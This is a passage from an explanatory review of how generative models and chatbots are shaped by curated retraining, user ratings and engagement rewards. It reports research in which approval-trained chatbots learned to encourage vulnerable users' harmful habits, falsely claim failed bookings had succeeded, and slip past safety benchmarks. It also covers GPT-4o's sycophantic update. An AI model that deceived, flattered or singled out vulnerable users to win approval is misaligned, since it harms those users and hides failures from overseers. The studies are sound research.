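When both selections feed the next round, they multiply each output's probability by exp(r_owner) and then by exp(r_public), so the two rewards add. C's rewards total 1.4, against 1 for each of the others, so C comes to dominate even though neither side likes it best. Adding each round's picks to the old data instead of replacing it would slow this process but not change the outcome.

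Going first gives the owner no advantage here, since the two factors have the same product in either order. With large pools, the strength of selection matters rather than the order, although Falahati's master's thesis, *Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models* (2026), describes the order as critical. If the owner's selection were g times as strong, A would have a total of g and C would have 0.7g + 0.7, so A would win only if g were more than about 2.3. An owner could reach that strength by filtering several times per round.

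The paper's proofs are in a separate extended version, but its equations show which assumption gives the owner priority. They set the next model equal to the distribution the owner selected, and the public's picks enter only the dataset. When the owner next selects from that dataset, the paper assumes it has the same distribution as the model's own output, which removes the public's influence.

Taken literally, this assumption implies too much. If the public's picks never reach the model, the public can't narrow down the owner's favourites either, so outputs that only the owner loves would survive in the second case as well. If the picks do reach the model, the two rewards are added together. The first two rows of the regime table still hold, because an output that both sides rank highest has the highest possible total, but the third row can fail, as it does with A, B and C. For all three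 rows to hold, the public's picks would have to count only as a tie-breaker among outputs that the owner likes equally.

The difference also affects whether either side can gain by misreporting its preferences. Falahati and colleagues state a theorem that neither can. That is true if the owner's favourites always win, because the owner then has nothing to gain and the public can only break ties. If the rewards are added together, a side can gain by exaggerating. An owner who reported rewards two and a half times their true size would get A instead of C.

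### Two small tests of the game

The experiments in *The Alignment Game* don't settle whether the owner's or the public's preferences prevail. In one, the data were points on a plane, and the owner and the public each had a circle. Each gave a reward of 1 to points inside its own circle and less to points farther outside it. In each of 100 rounds, the owner selected 100 points, a simple statistical model generated 200 new ones from those, and the public selected 50 to add to the data. When the circles didn't overlap, the points ended up in the part of the owner's circle that the public liked best.

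But this test contained no good compromise. The reward drops abruptly at a circle's edge, so a point midway between the circles gets −1 from each side, or −2 in total. The point on the owner's edge nearest the public's circle gets 1 from the owner and −2 from the public, or −1 in total. That point would therefore beat the midpoint even if the two rewards were simply added.

The other experiment retrained GPT-2 on sentences of various lengths. When the owner's and the public's preferred lengths didn't overlap, sentences settled at around four words. Whether this result fits the theorem depends on the owner's range, which the paper reports in two different ways. The paper's text gives the owner's range as one to three words and the public's as five or six, which would make four words a compromise outside both ranges. The caption of the results figure gives the owner's range as three to four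 words, which would make four words the owner's preferred length closest to the public's, as the theorem predicts.

### Taking turns at random

A real public consists of many people with different tastes, and each of them picks separately. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, study a loop closer to this. One of two rewards governs each pick, the first with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. With large pools,

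pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · [q · exp(r₁(x))/E[exp(r₁)] + (1 − q) · exp(r₂(x))/E[exp(r₂)]].

The formula averages the two factors instead of multiplying them, which can preserve both sides' favourites. As A becomes common, the average of exp(r₁) rises, so the first group's picks do less to increase A's share. B is then rare, so its share grows a lot whenever the second group picks.

With only A and B, rewards of 1 and 0, and equal turns, the shares settle at 50% each from any starting mix that contains both. If the rewards are 3 and 0 and the first group makes 70% of the picks, A settles at 72%. The paper proves that A's share approaches q, the first group's share of the picks, as the two groups' tastes become more sharply opposed. It interprets this as a fair compromise, using a standard formula from bargaining theory in which q is the first group's bargaining weight. But an owner who can choose how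 often each group's picks count can still choose q.

A small group may lose its favourite. With rewards of 1 and 0, a group's favourite survives only if the group makes more than about 27% of the picks. With rewards of 3 and 0, about 5% is enough, so a stronger preference can make up for a smaller group.

The proof also requires every other output to lose ground in each round, and a good compromise can break this condition. Suppose C is brought back, with a reward of 0.7 from both groups. When A and B each have half of the output, the average of exp(r) is 1.86 for both groups, while exp(0.7) is 2.01. C therefore grows by about 8% a round while it is still rare and eventually takes over, as would any compromise with a reward above 0.62 from both groups. Starting from equal shares, C needs about 50 rounds to reach the 96% share that it reached in ten when the rewards were added together. Taking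 turns protects favourites best when people feel strongly about them. If all rewards were five times as large, A and B would survive and C would disappear, whereas C would still win if the rewards were added together.

This loop also limits the best-known claim in *The Alignment Game*, its impossibility theorem. The theorem concerns three properties that a designer might want when the owner's and public's favourites differ:

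- Outputs that only the owner loves and outputs that only the public loves both keep a lasting share.
- Swapping the two sides' preferences doesn't change the result.
- The result doesn't depend on the mix of outputs at the start.

Falahati and colleagues say that no repeated selection by the Bradley–Terry rule can have all three properties. But taking equal turns at random has all three in the case with only A and B, so the theorem can apply only to the game in which the owner selects first and the public second. Even there, it isn't much of a trade-off, because a designer who gave up the other two properties still wouldn't get the first. In every row of the regime table where favourites differ, at least one side loses the outputs that only it loves.

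### When tastes move with the model

All these results assume fixed preferences. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets preferences drift towards the model's output, much as users' tastes drift towards what they are shown in some models of recommenders. The reward r is the dot product of two lists of numbers, one for users' tastes (w) and one for the output, as in X's software. Here r lies between −1 and 1. Users pick by the Luce rule with r multiplied by τ, so a larger τ makes them more likely to pick the output with the highest reward. After each round, w moves a fraction β of the way towards the average output.

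Drift in users' tastes can change which output wins. Suppose that 80% of a model's output is A and 20% is B, but users slightly prefer B, with rewards of 0.55 for B and 0.45 for A. Suppose also that τ is 5 and pools are large. If tastes stay fixed, A's odds shrink by 39% each round, and B overtakes A in the third. If tastes move halfway towards the model's output each round, A drops to 71% after the first round, but by then users prefer it, and its share reaches 98% after the third. If tastes move only 1% of the way each round, B still wins.

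Without reference data, any output can take over permanently. Wei and colleagues proved that once an output is common enough and users' tastes are close enough to it, its share grows to 100% and tastes settle on it. But when outputs have nothing in common, the theorem applies only if that output already makes up at least 87.5% of what the model produces.

Their main experiment, also on CIFAR-10, set τ to 5 and β to 0.01. It started from a much earlier point, when about 10% of the model's images were airplanes, and with users who initially preferred only airplanes. In each round, the model generated 10,000 images, and the researchers selected 5,000 for retraining. After 20 rounds, over 95% of the images were airplanes. When users initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead.

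This shows lock-in but is weak evidence about drifting tastes. At a β of 0.01, tastes can move at most 18% of the way towards the model's output in 20 rounds. Users who wanted airplanes at the start and never changed would have produced much the same result, as in the earlier airplane experiment by Ferbach and colleagues. Wei and colleagues report that other values of β changed how fast preferences drifted but not the lock-in. A better test would start with a model that mostly makes one thing and users who slightly prefer another, as in the example with A and B.

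### How much reference data is enough?

Wei and colleagues also proved that enough reference data leads the model and its users to a single resting point, wherever they start. The condition is

η · (L_p + 2L_w) < 1, with L_p = 2e^(2τ) · (2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τ · e^(4τ),

where η is the share of synthetic data, so 1 − η is the share of reference data. For any τ above zero, L_p is more than 6, so the theorem always requires more than five-sixths reference data. It usually requires far more. With τ at 1, the reference share must be over 99.7%. With τ at 5, as in the experiment, the theorem allows only about one synthetic image in every 10.7 billion.

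In the experiment, 10% of the images were synthetic and the other 90% were drawn evenly from the real photos. Each of the ten classes stayed close to 10% for 20 rounds, whether users initially preferred airplanes or cats. This result is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't cover it. Wei and colleagues say that the bound is a worst case and that much less reference data may be enough in practice.

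Simple arithmetic explains most of the result. If 90% of the training images are an even mix of ten classes, each class makes up between 9% and 19% of the training set, whatever users pick. Two runs would therefore look similar even if tastes were converging to different points. The theorem is about whether the starting point matters in the long run. Much less reference data is enough to keep some variety, because any amount gives each class it contains a minimum share.

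The choice of reference data matters as much as the amount. Wei and colleagues set a target of at least 8% each for frogs, horses, ships and trucks, and assumed that real photos of these classes were expensive to collect.

| Reference data | Share of training set | Lowest share among the four classes after 20 rounds | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix of all classes | 50% | 5.9% | 41,000 |
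| Even mix of all classes | 80% | 9.7% | 65,600 |
| Chosen for the target | 33% | 8.4% | 44,043 |

The chosen mix met the target with a third less reference data than the larger even mix. When reference data make up a third of the training set, each protected class has to be about 24% of them to be guaranteed 8% of the output, so the four classes together take up nearly all the reference data. Reference data of this kind work as a quota, and whoever selects them, often the owner, decides which outputs survive.

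### When some raters are dishonest

People may also pick outputs that they don't actually like, for instance because someone pays them to promote a product. Wei and Zhang let a fraction φ of raters choose by a different reward, s, while the rest choose honestly by r. They then ask whether the average of exp(r) for honest users still rises. The lower limit on its change has two parts, one proportional to

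(1 − φ) · Var(exp(r))

and the other to

φ · Cov(exp(r), exp(s)).

The variance is never negative, so honest picks always push the average up. The covariance measures whether honest and dishonest raters tend to favour the same outputs among those the model currently makes. If it is positive, the model still moves towards what honest users want. Raters who click at random have a covariance of zero, so they slow the process without redirecting it. If the covariance is negative, the average is no longer guaranteed to rise and may oscillate or fall.

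The honest raters' favourite can still win when the covariance is negative. The large-pool formula is the same as the one for two groups taking turns at random, with φ as the second group's share of the picks. Suppose there are two outputs, honest raters give them rewards of 1 and 0, and dishonest raters reverse these. The covariance is negative throughout, but the honest raters' favourite still takes over completely if dishonest raters make less than about 27% of the picks. Its share settles at 93% if they make 30% of the picks, and at 72% if they make 40%.

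The shared formula also means that a developer can't tell a dishonest group from an honest minority with unusual tastes by their picks alone. Discarding ratings that disagree with the majority would remove both groups' ratings.

Wei and Zhang conclude that adding real data is not a sufficient defence, because honest users' average reward may still fall below its level in the real data if the covariance is negative. Real data still limit the damage, since dishonest raters can't eliminate the minimum shares. Honest picks can also cause problems. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) studies models that train on one another's outputs, where one model can pick up the preferences of another model's users.

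### Planning for the next reward model

The reward model that scores a chatbot's answers is only an estimate, so developers often refit it to raters' comparisons of the chatbot's latest answers and then train the chatbot again. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes how this form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can fail. The chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining the reward model on many such answers can reinforce the mistake. The paper calls this alignment collapse. In its small simulations, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people valued.

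Ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan worked out what changes if training takes into account how today's answers will alter the next reward model. The chatbot's objective gains an extra term, which in a simplified form is

−(r − U) · ‖∇r‖²,

where r is the answer's current score, U is its true value to people, and ‖∇r‖² measures how much training on that one answer would change its score. The term penalises overrated answers and favours underrated ones.

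Suppose one answer scores 8 but is really worth 5, another scores 7 and is worth 7, and ‖∇r‖² is 0.5 for both. Ordinary training favors the first answer. The extra term lowers the first answer's score to 6.5 and leaves the second at 7, so training favors the second instead. Anticipating the next refit helps because the refit should pull the first answer's score down towards 5, and a strategy built on the old score would then do worse.

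The researchers tested this on a small Llama model over 500 rounds, with another, frozen Llama model standing in for human raters. A Qwen model then judged the results on 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Excluding ties, the version with the extra term won 63% of comparisons with ordinary training. However, it used the stand-in rater's true preferences to choose answers, which no developer could do with real people. A practical version, which estimated the error from how scores had changed between successive reward models, won 55% (242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties).

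The true value U never changes in this set-up, because the frozen model had the same preferences in round 500 as in round 1. The chatbot could therefore influence only the estimate of U, and better planning meant anticipating corrections to that estimate. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan don't consider raters whose preferences change in response to the chatbot. With such raters, the same foresight could be harmful. For example, an answer might score 5 and be worth 5 to people now, but be worth 7 to them after a month of similar answers. If the refit will use 7 as its target, the extra term becomes −(5 − 7) × 0.5 = 1, which is a bonus for changing what people want. A feed optimized over a long horizon has the same incentive to shift its users' tastes.

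The practical version might even strengthen this incentive without explicitly predicting what people will want. Its simplest form gives a bonus to answers whose scores rose at the last refit. The bonus is the same whether a score rose because the reward model had underrated the answer or because raters have grown fond of what the chatbot keeps giving them.

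## Do chatbots trained on users' approval learn to manipulate?

A chatbot can get a thumbs-up for a good answer, or for a bad answer that the user likes. Training on thumbs-ups makes both more likely. Developers have mostly relied on paid raters, but ordinary users' ratings cost nothing and reflect what keeps customers happy. They are also easier to exploit, because a user may have just told the model about their fears and habits, while the model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer.

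In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave the first controlled demonstration that chatbots trained on users' approval can learn to manipulate them. They started with a small Llama model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and had it talk to simulated users in four kinds of situation.

| Task | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
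|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a habit the user wanted to indulge, such as drinking or gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the error | Say the booking had worked, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
| Advice on trying something risky | The user tries it and enjoys it, which raises later ratings | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
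| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 openings for these conversations, and other language models played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers picked the conversations with the highest and lowest ratings, then trained the chatbot to write more replies like the well-rated ones and fewer like the badly rated ones. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because it doesn't need two answers to the same question.

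Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. It also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which is more than three times the size of the Llama model.

In the booking task, users can't see the tool fail, so even a sensible person might thank the chatbot for a ticket that was never booked. In the therapy task, users rate bad advice highly because of a weakness that only some people have, so the researchers ran another version in which few users had it.

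### How a model can single out 2% of users

In this version, as few as 2% of the simulated users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful habits. Their background notes implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' notes described independent people. After training, the chatbot encouraged the vulnerable users' harmful habits and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the notes didn't mention gullibility, so other differences between the users were enough for it to tell them apart.

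A hypothetical example shows why a vulnerable group matters even if it is only 2% of users. Suppose vulnerable users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and honest advice 30% of the time, while other users approve of encouragement 10% of the time and honest advice 60%. Giving everyone honest advice gets 59.4% approval, and giving everyone encouragement gets 11.6%. Encouraging only the vulnerable users and giving everyone else honest advice gets 60.6%. A company might not notice a 1.2-point gain in average approval, but nothing in the reward discourages the model from treating vulnerable users this way.

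The training method may have amplified vulnerable users' influence. In most runs, the researchers selected only a sixteenth of the conversations as good examples. If they chose from all users' conversations together and vulnerable users gave the highest ratings, that 2% of users could have supplied about a third of the good examples. Training on a random sample of ratings would give them less weight.

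Public tests mostly missed the problem. The trained models often scored about the same as before on tests for toxic language and sycophancy (unwarranted flattery or agreement). When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores matched the original model's.

The researchers also had one trained model write out its reasoning before answering. Its reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, though the researchers warn that written reasoning may not reflect what produces an answer.

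As in the simulations of feeds, the researchers built the weakness into the experiment, so it can't show how many real people rate chatbots this way. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" because the model exploits flaws in how people rate without needing to change what they want. They also tried rewarding the chatbot over up to ten steps of conversation, but training became unstable and produced not much more harmful behaviour than one or two steps had.

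### Fixes that partly worked

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into every round. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harm in the therapy task. But they improved the model's scores on the public tests, so a developer relying on those tests could have thought the problem was solved.

Another fix used GPT-4o-mini to check conversations for harm before the chatbot trained on them. The researchers tried several versions of this filter, which often helped, but none was clearly best. In the therapy and political tasks, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, yet the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of their trips, for example by raising doubts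 about the weather in New York. Users might never notice this kind of manipulation, whereas they would eventually discover a missing ticket.

Later studies support parts of this account but did not repeat the 2% experiment. The models that El and Zou trained on simulated audiences' choices also mostly became more harmful, but each learned to please a whole audience, so it had no individual to target. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that leading models' rates of manipulation varied widely with the prompt and the scenario. The most extreme rates occurred only when instructions openly permitted manipulation, and a model's ranking on one task didn't carry over to others. This supports the warning about relying on a few public tests, though the study measured finished models, not the effect of training them on approval.

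### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to a failure in a real product less than six months after Williams and colleagues published their results. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

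OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this reward combined with other changes, including changes to memory and to how recent the data were, to weaken the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and didn't say how much each change contributed.

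Whether a chatbot learns to flatter users can depend on how much weight its training gives to their approval. Suppose an answer's reward is its score on the main signal plus w times its approval rate. An honest answer scores 1.0 and gets 50% approval, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and gets 90%. With w at 0.25, the honest answer earns the higher reward, 1.125 to 1.025. If the chatbot's owner raises w to 1, the flattering answer earns more, 1.7 to 1.5, even though users' ratings haven't changed.

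The update generally did well in OpenAI's tests before the launch, and people who tried it in a small live trial liked it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings and by which of two answers people prefer, and a model trained to win thumbs-ups should do well on those measures whether or not it flatters people. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI went by the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong.

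Afterwards, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases and would let problems such as deception block a launch even when the trial figures looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, but didn't promise to stop using thumbs ratings, which it described as often useful. In its first statement, it said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would count against flattery that people come to regret, but rewarding long-term satisfaction can also favour changing what people want.

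The episode is good evidence that rewarding approval can make a widely used chatbot more sycophantic. OpenAI did not report any targeting like that in the simulation, but it said that remembering details about a user had made sycophancy worse in some cases. Such memories could contain the kind of information the simulated chatbot used to find vulnerable users.

### What real ratings reward

Anthropic has published evidence about ratings of its own chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to look for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed moral judgments or personal decisions over to Claude. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations.

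In a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Among users who showed signs of having been harmed, those who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Those who had acted on Claude's words in ways that didn't fit their values, for example by sending a message it wrote, often expressed regret and gave ratings well below average. So ratings can reflect harm that users notice straight away while failing to reflect false beliefs they still hold.

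These figures don't show that the risky content caused the high ratings, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Users who rate answers may also differ from those who don't.

Sharma and colleagues also tested Anthropic's preference model (another name for a reward model). They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out risky answers, generated up to 32 answers to each and used the model to choose among them. This made risky answers neither much more nor much less common, whereas users' raw ratings strongly favored them.

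### Flattery in controlled experiments

Experiments can compare how people react to flattery and criticism in similar situations. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported two experiments on personal conflicts. They added a third in the version published in *Science* in 2026, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 Americans recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the affirming chatbot felt about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 0.46 points higher for quality, trusted it more and were 0.61 points more inclined to use it again.

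In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict, read a reply and wrote to the other person. About 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one. Telling participants that a human rather than an AI had written the reply made them trust it more, but made no significant difference to how much flattery changed their judgment.

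None of these experiments included a neutral chatbot, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Without one, criticism could account for some of the difference. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared flattering, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems with one version in 12 sessions or were in a control group without a chatbot.

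People who used the flattering version were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7. They also preferred friends and family over the chatbot for advice by a smaller margin, with a difference of 0.37 points between the groups. But they were no more certain of their views and no less intellectually humble, and they spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, participants who had one conversation with the flattering version didn't blame the other person in a conflict more than those who talked to the neutral version.

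These null results suggest that part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. This would still matter for training, because rewarding approval would favour answers that don't mention a user's mistake over answers that point it out.

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three versions without labels and choose which to keep talking to. The flattering version received 54.6% of the choices, well above the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

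Whether weeks of flattery make people want more of it has not been tested, since the people who made this choice had exchanged only a few messages with each version. Ibrahim and colleagues did find that participants felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, especially by the flattering version. Offering participants all three versions at the end of such a study would show whether their preferences had shifted.

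### Writing assistants with a slant

A chatbot can also change people's opinions without flattering them. In an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and co-authors (2023), people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with help from an AI writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The slant affected the opinions in the finished texts, which Sharma and colleagues would count as a distortion of the writer's actions. It also affected participants' own answers in a survey afterwards. Later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and co-authors found similar shifts on other social issues, and warning people that the assistant might be biased didn't prevent these shifts.

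The bias in these experiments came from the researchers, not from training on approval. In a real product, it could come from the owner or the training data. But if people then rate the suggestions, their ratings will reflect opinions the assistant has already influenced. Wei and colleagues cite this kind of result as a reason to model preferences as changing with a model's output. The result supports the direction of change they assume, but surveys taken right after a writing task can't show how long the change lasts.

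### Rewards for staying and spending

Chai Research openly described optimising for engagement in an early paper, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), since keeping people talking was the purpose of its chatbot app. Irvine and co-authors trained a reward model on signs of engagement in users' conversations and used it to reject low-scoring replies. In live tests, conversations became up to 70% longer and user retention rose by more than 30%.

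OpenAI has confirmed that it has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, and that usage patterns help it judge new versions before release. In August 2025, it said it didn't measure success by time spent or clicks, but did pay attention to whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly. In January 2026, when it announced tests of advertising in ChatGPT, it said that ads wouldn't influence answers and that it didn't optimise for time spent.

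These statements leave out the full list of rewards and their weights, so outsiders can't tell how much return visits count. People come back to a chatbot that solves their problems, but they may also come back to one that always takes their side. Choosing between versions by how much people use them could favour flattery even if no version had been trained on usage, much as selection increased the drift in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site.

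### When approval is informative

Ignoring users' ratings would throw away useful information. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A user knows whether an answer fixed their spreadsheet, while a paid rater reading the conversation may have to guess. Feeling understood can also benefit someone with a problem, so preferring a sympathetic chatbot isn't necessarily a mistake.

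Ratings are most reliable when people can check the result before rating it. Someone can paste a formula into a spreadsheet and see at once whether it works, but can't easily check a chatbot's verdict on a former partner. In the booking task, the chatbot's lie earned a thumbs-up in the chat, but a user asked for a rating at the airport would already have discovered it.

Whether a chatbot learns to manipulate also depends on how much information it has about the rater. If it can't tell users apart, harmful advice that pleases 2% of them lowers its approval among the other 98%. In the invented example above, the strategy gains 1.2 points when the model can identify the vulnerable users and loses almost 48 when it must treat everyone alike. Personalisation removes this protection, though it also lets a chatbot give more suitable advice.

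Finally, a developer needs some measure of quality that doesn't depend on users' approval. In April 2025, OpenAI's expert testers provided one when they raised doubts about the model, but the company gave more weight to a trial that measured whether people liked it.

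## Which preferences count, and when is changing them manipulation?

A platform designed only to make its users happy could still serve them badly, because it records what they did but not whether they were glad afterwards. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that somebody would take them away. The host could refill a bowl of salad without much worry, because guests are less likely to regret eating salad.

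### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Their model gives each user two selves who share one feed. The impulsive self reacts to items as they come up, and when one grabs it, the user moves on to the next item without deciding anything. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app in the first place, knowing how such visits usually turn out. Four numbers describe a visit:

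- v is the average value to the reflective self of an item it still wants.
- W is what the user could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the chance that an item grabs the impulsive self, which the paper calls moreishness.

The average length of a visit and its average net value to the reflective self are

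items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p).

Here 1/(1 − q) is the number of items the reflective self wants, and p/(1 − p) is the number the user watches after the reflective self has had enough. Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5.

| Moreishness (p) | Items watched | Value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
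| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

A company that measured only how much a user watched would see steady improvement until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why some of the heaviest users announce that they are deleting their accounts.

More engagement can be good for the user in this model. If more gripping items were also better, with v equal to 3 + 2p, raising p from 0 to 0.5 would lengthen the visit from two items to three and raise its value from 4 to 5. Value would fall only if p rose above 0.5. Visits can also get longer and less valuable without any impulsive viewing. Cutting a repair tutorial into instalments might raise q to 0.75 and lower v to 1.75. With p at 0, the user would then watch four items instead of two and get a value of 3 instead of 4. The platform can't tell these cases apart by the length of visits.

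### What Twitter users said they wanted

When researchers asked Twitter users what they wanted to see, the answers conflicted with the engagement ranking mainly on political posts. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to save the first ten tweets in each user's engagement-ranked feed, and also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated the tweets in shuffled order and said, among other things, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like each one.

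The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
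| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own trials had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement feed, so their behaviour favours that feed, while their stated wishes about political tweets slightly favour the chronological one. On a scale from −1 (don't want such tweets) to 1 (want them), political tweets averaged 0.47 in the engagement feed and 0.52 in the chronological one, so users wanted them far more often than not in both. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. And users may have found some of the accounts they follow through the algorithm, which would make the two feeds more alike.

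Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by the user's own ratings and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. But most of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A variant that broke ties between equally rated tweets by favoring the less hostile one greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side. A real platform might do better, since it has far more than 20 tweets to choose from and could look for civil posts by the other side.

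### Ranking by stated values

A platform could ask users about their values instead of about individual posts. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) uses 19 values, such as caring, tradition and pleasure, from a widely used psychological theory. A language model scores each tweet from 0 to 6 on every value. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the software ranks tweets by the weighted sum of their scores. If a user sets caring to 1, wealth to −0.5 and the other values to 0, a tweet that scores 4 for caring and 2 for wealth gets 3 points.

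In one experiment, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then saw two versions of their own X feed and tried to pick out the one that software had ranked by a value they held strongly. They succeeded in 76% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. In another experiment, 250 people used sliders to set the weight given to each value themselves, and the success rate was 63%. It was about 73% for people who moved one slider and 62% for those who moved several.

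The slider feeds' ordering was almost uncorrelated with X's ordering of the same tweets, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. The correlation alone can't support that, because sorting the tweets alphabetically would probably give a figure near zero too. The experiments are good evidence that users can steer a feed by stating values, but they tested whether people could recognise a value-ranked feed, not whether they liked it better.

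### Can people say what they want?

Stated wishes are also imperfect evidence. People's slider settings matched their questionnaire answers only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.39. Someone who values tradition may still open X for the jokes, or one of the two measures may be poor.

Franklin and colleagues also question whether calm reflection should decide which preferences count. Some people feel that their true preferences come out in emotional moments, and some research has found that emotional decisions are more consistent than unemotional ones. A weak wish to be the kind of person who watches documentaries shouldn't automatically override a strong love of football. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones, but their model doesn't provide evidence for this.

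Surveys can still be useful even if they are only partly right. They produce far less data than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them mainly to identify where engagement is a trustworthy guide. A company can keep relying on engagement for the kinds of content where changes that raise it also raise satisfaction, but should rely on it less where those changes lower satisfaction.

Comparing people's satisfaction after short and long visits is also informative. In the example above with p at 0.75, a three-item visit leaves the reflective self 2.2 better off on average, while a ten-item visit leaves it 1.5 worse off. This pattern would still appear if people overstated their satisfaction by the same amount after every visit. A company could also ask people how long they want to spend on the platform and compare that with how long they actually spend. In this example, they would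 want to stay for two items but would stay for five.

### When the later self approves

These checks assume that users' preferences stay the same while the company measures them. If a feed changes what people want on reflection, their clicks and survey answers can improve together.

Standard reinforcement learning uses a single reward function, R(s, a, s′), to score an action a that takes the world from state s to state s′. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a separate function R_θ for each state of mind θ that a person could be in, and the system's actions can move the person from one θ to another. The designer therefore has to decide which state of mind's reward function should score each action.

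In one of their examples, a user called Bob hates conspiracy videos and would score each one −100. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who would score each one +100. Leaving Bob alone would score 0, but the total for showing him three videos in a row depends on which version of Bob judges them.

| Who judges | Total for three videos |
|---|---|
| Bob as he is when each video starts | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
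| Bob as he was at the beginning | −300 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +300 |

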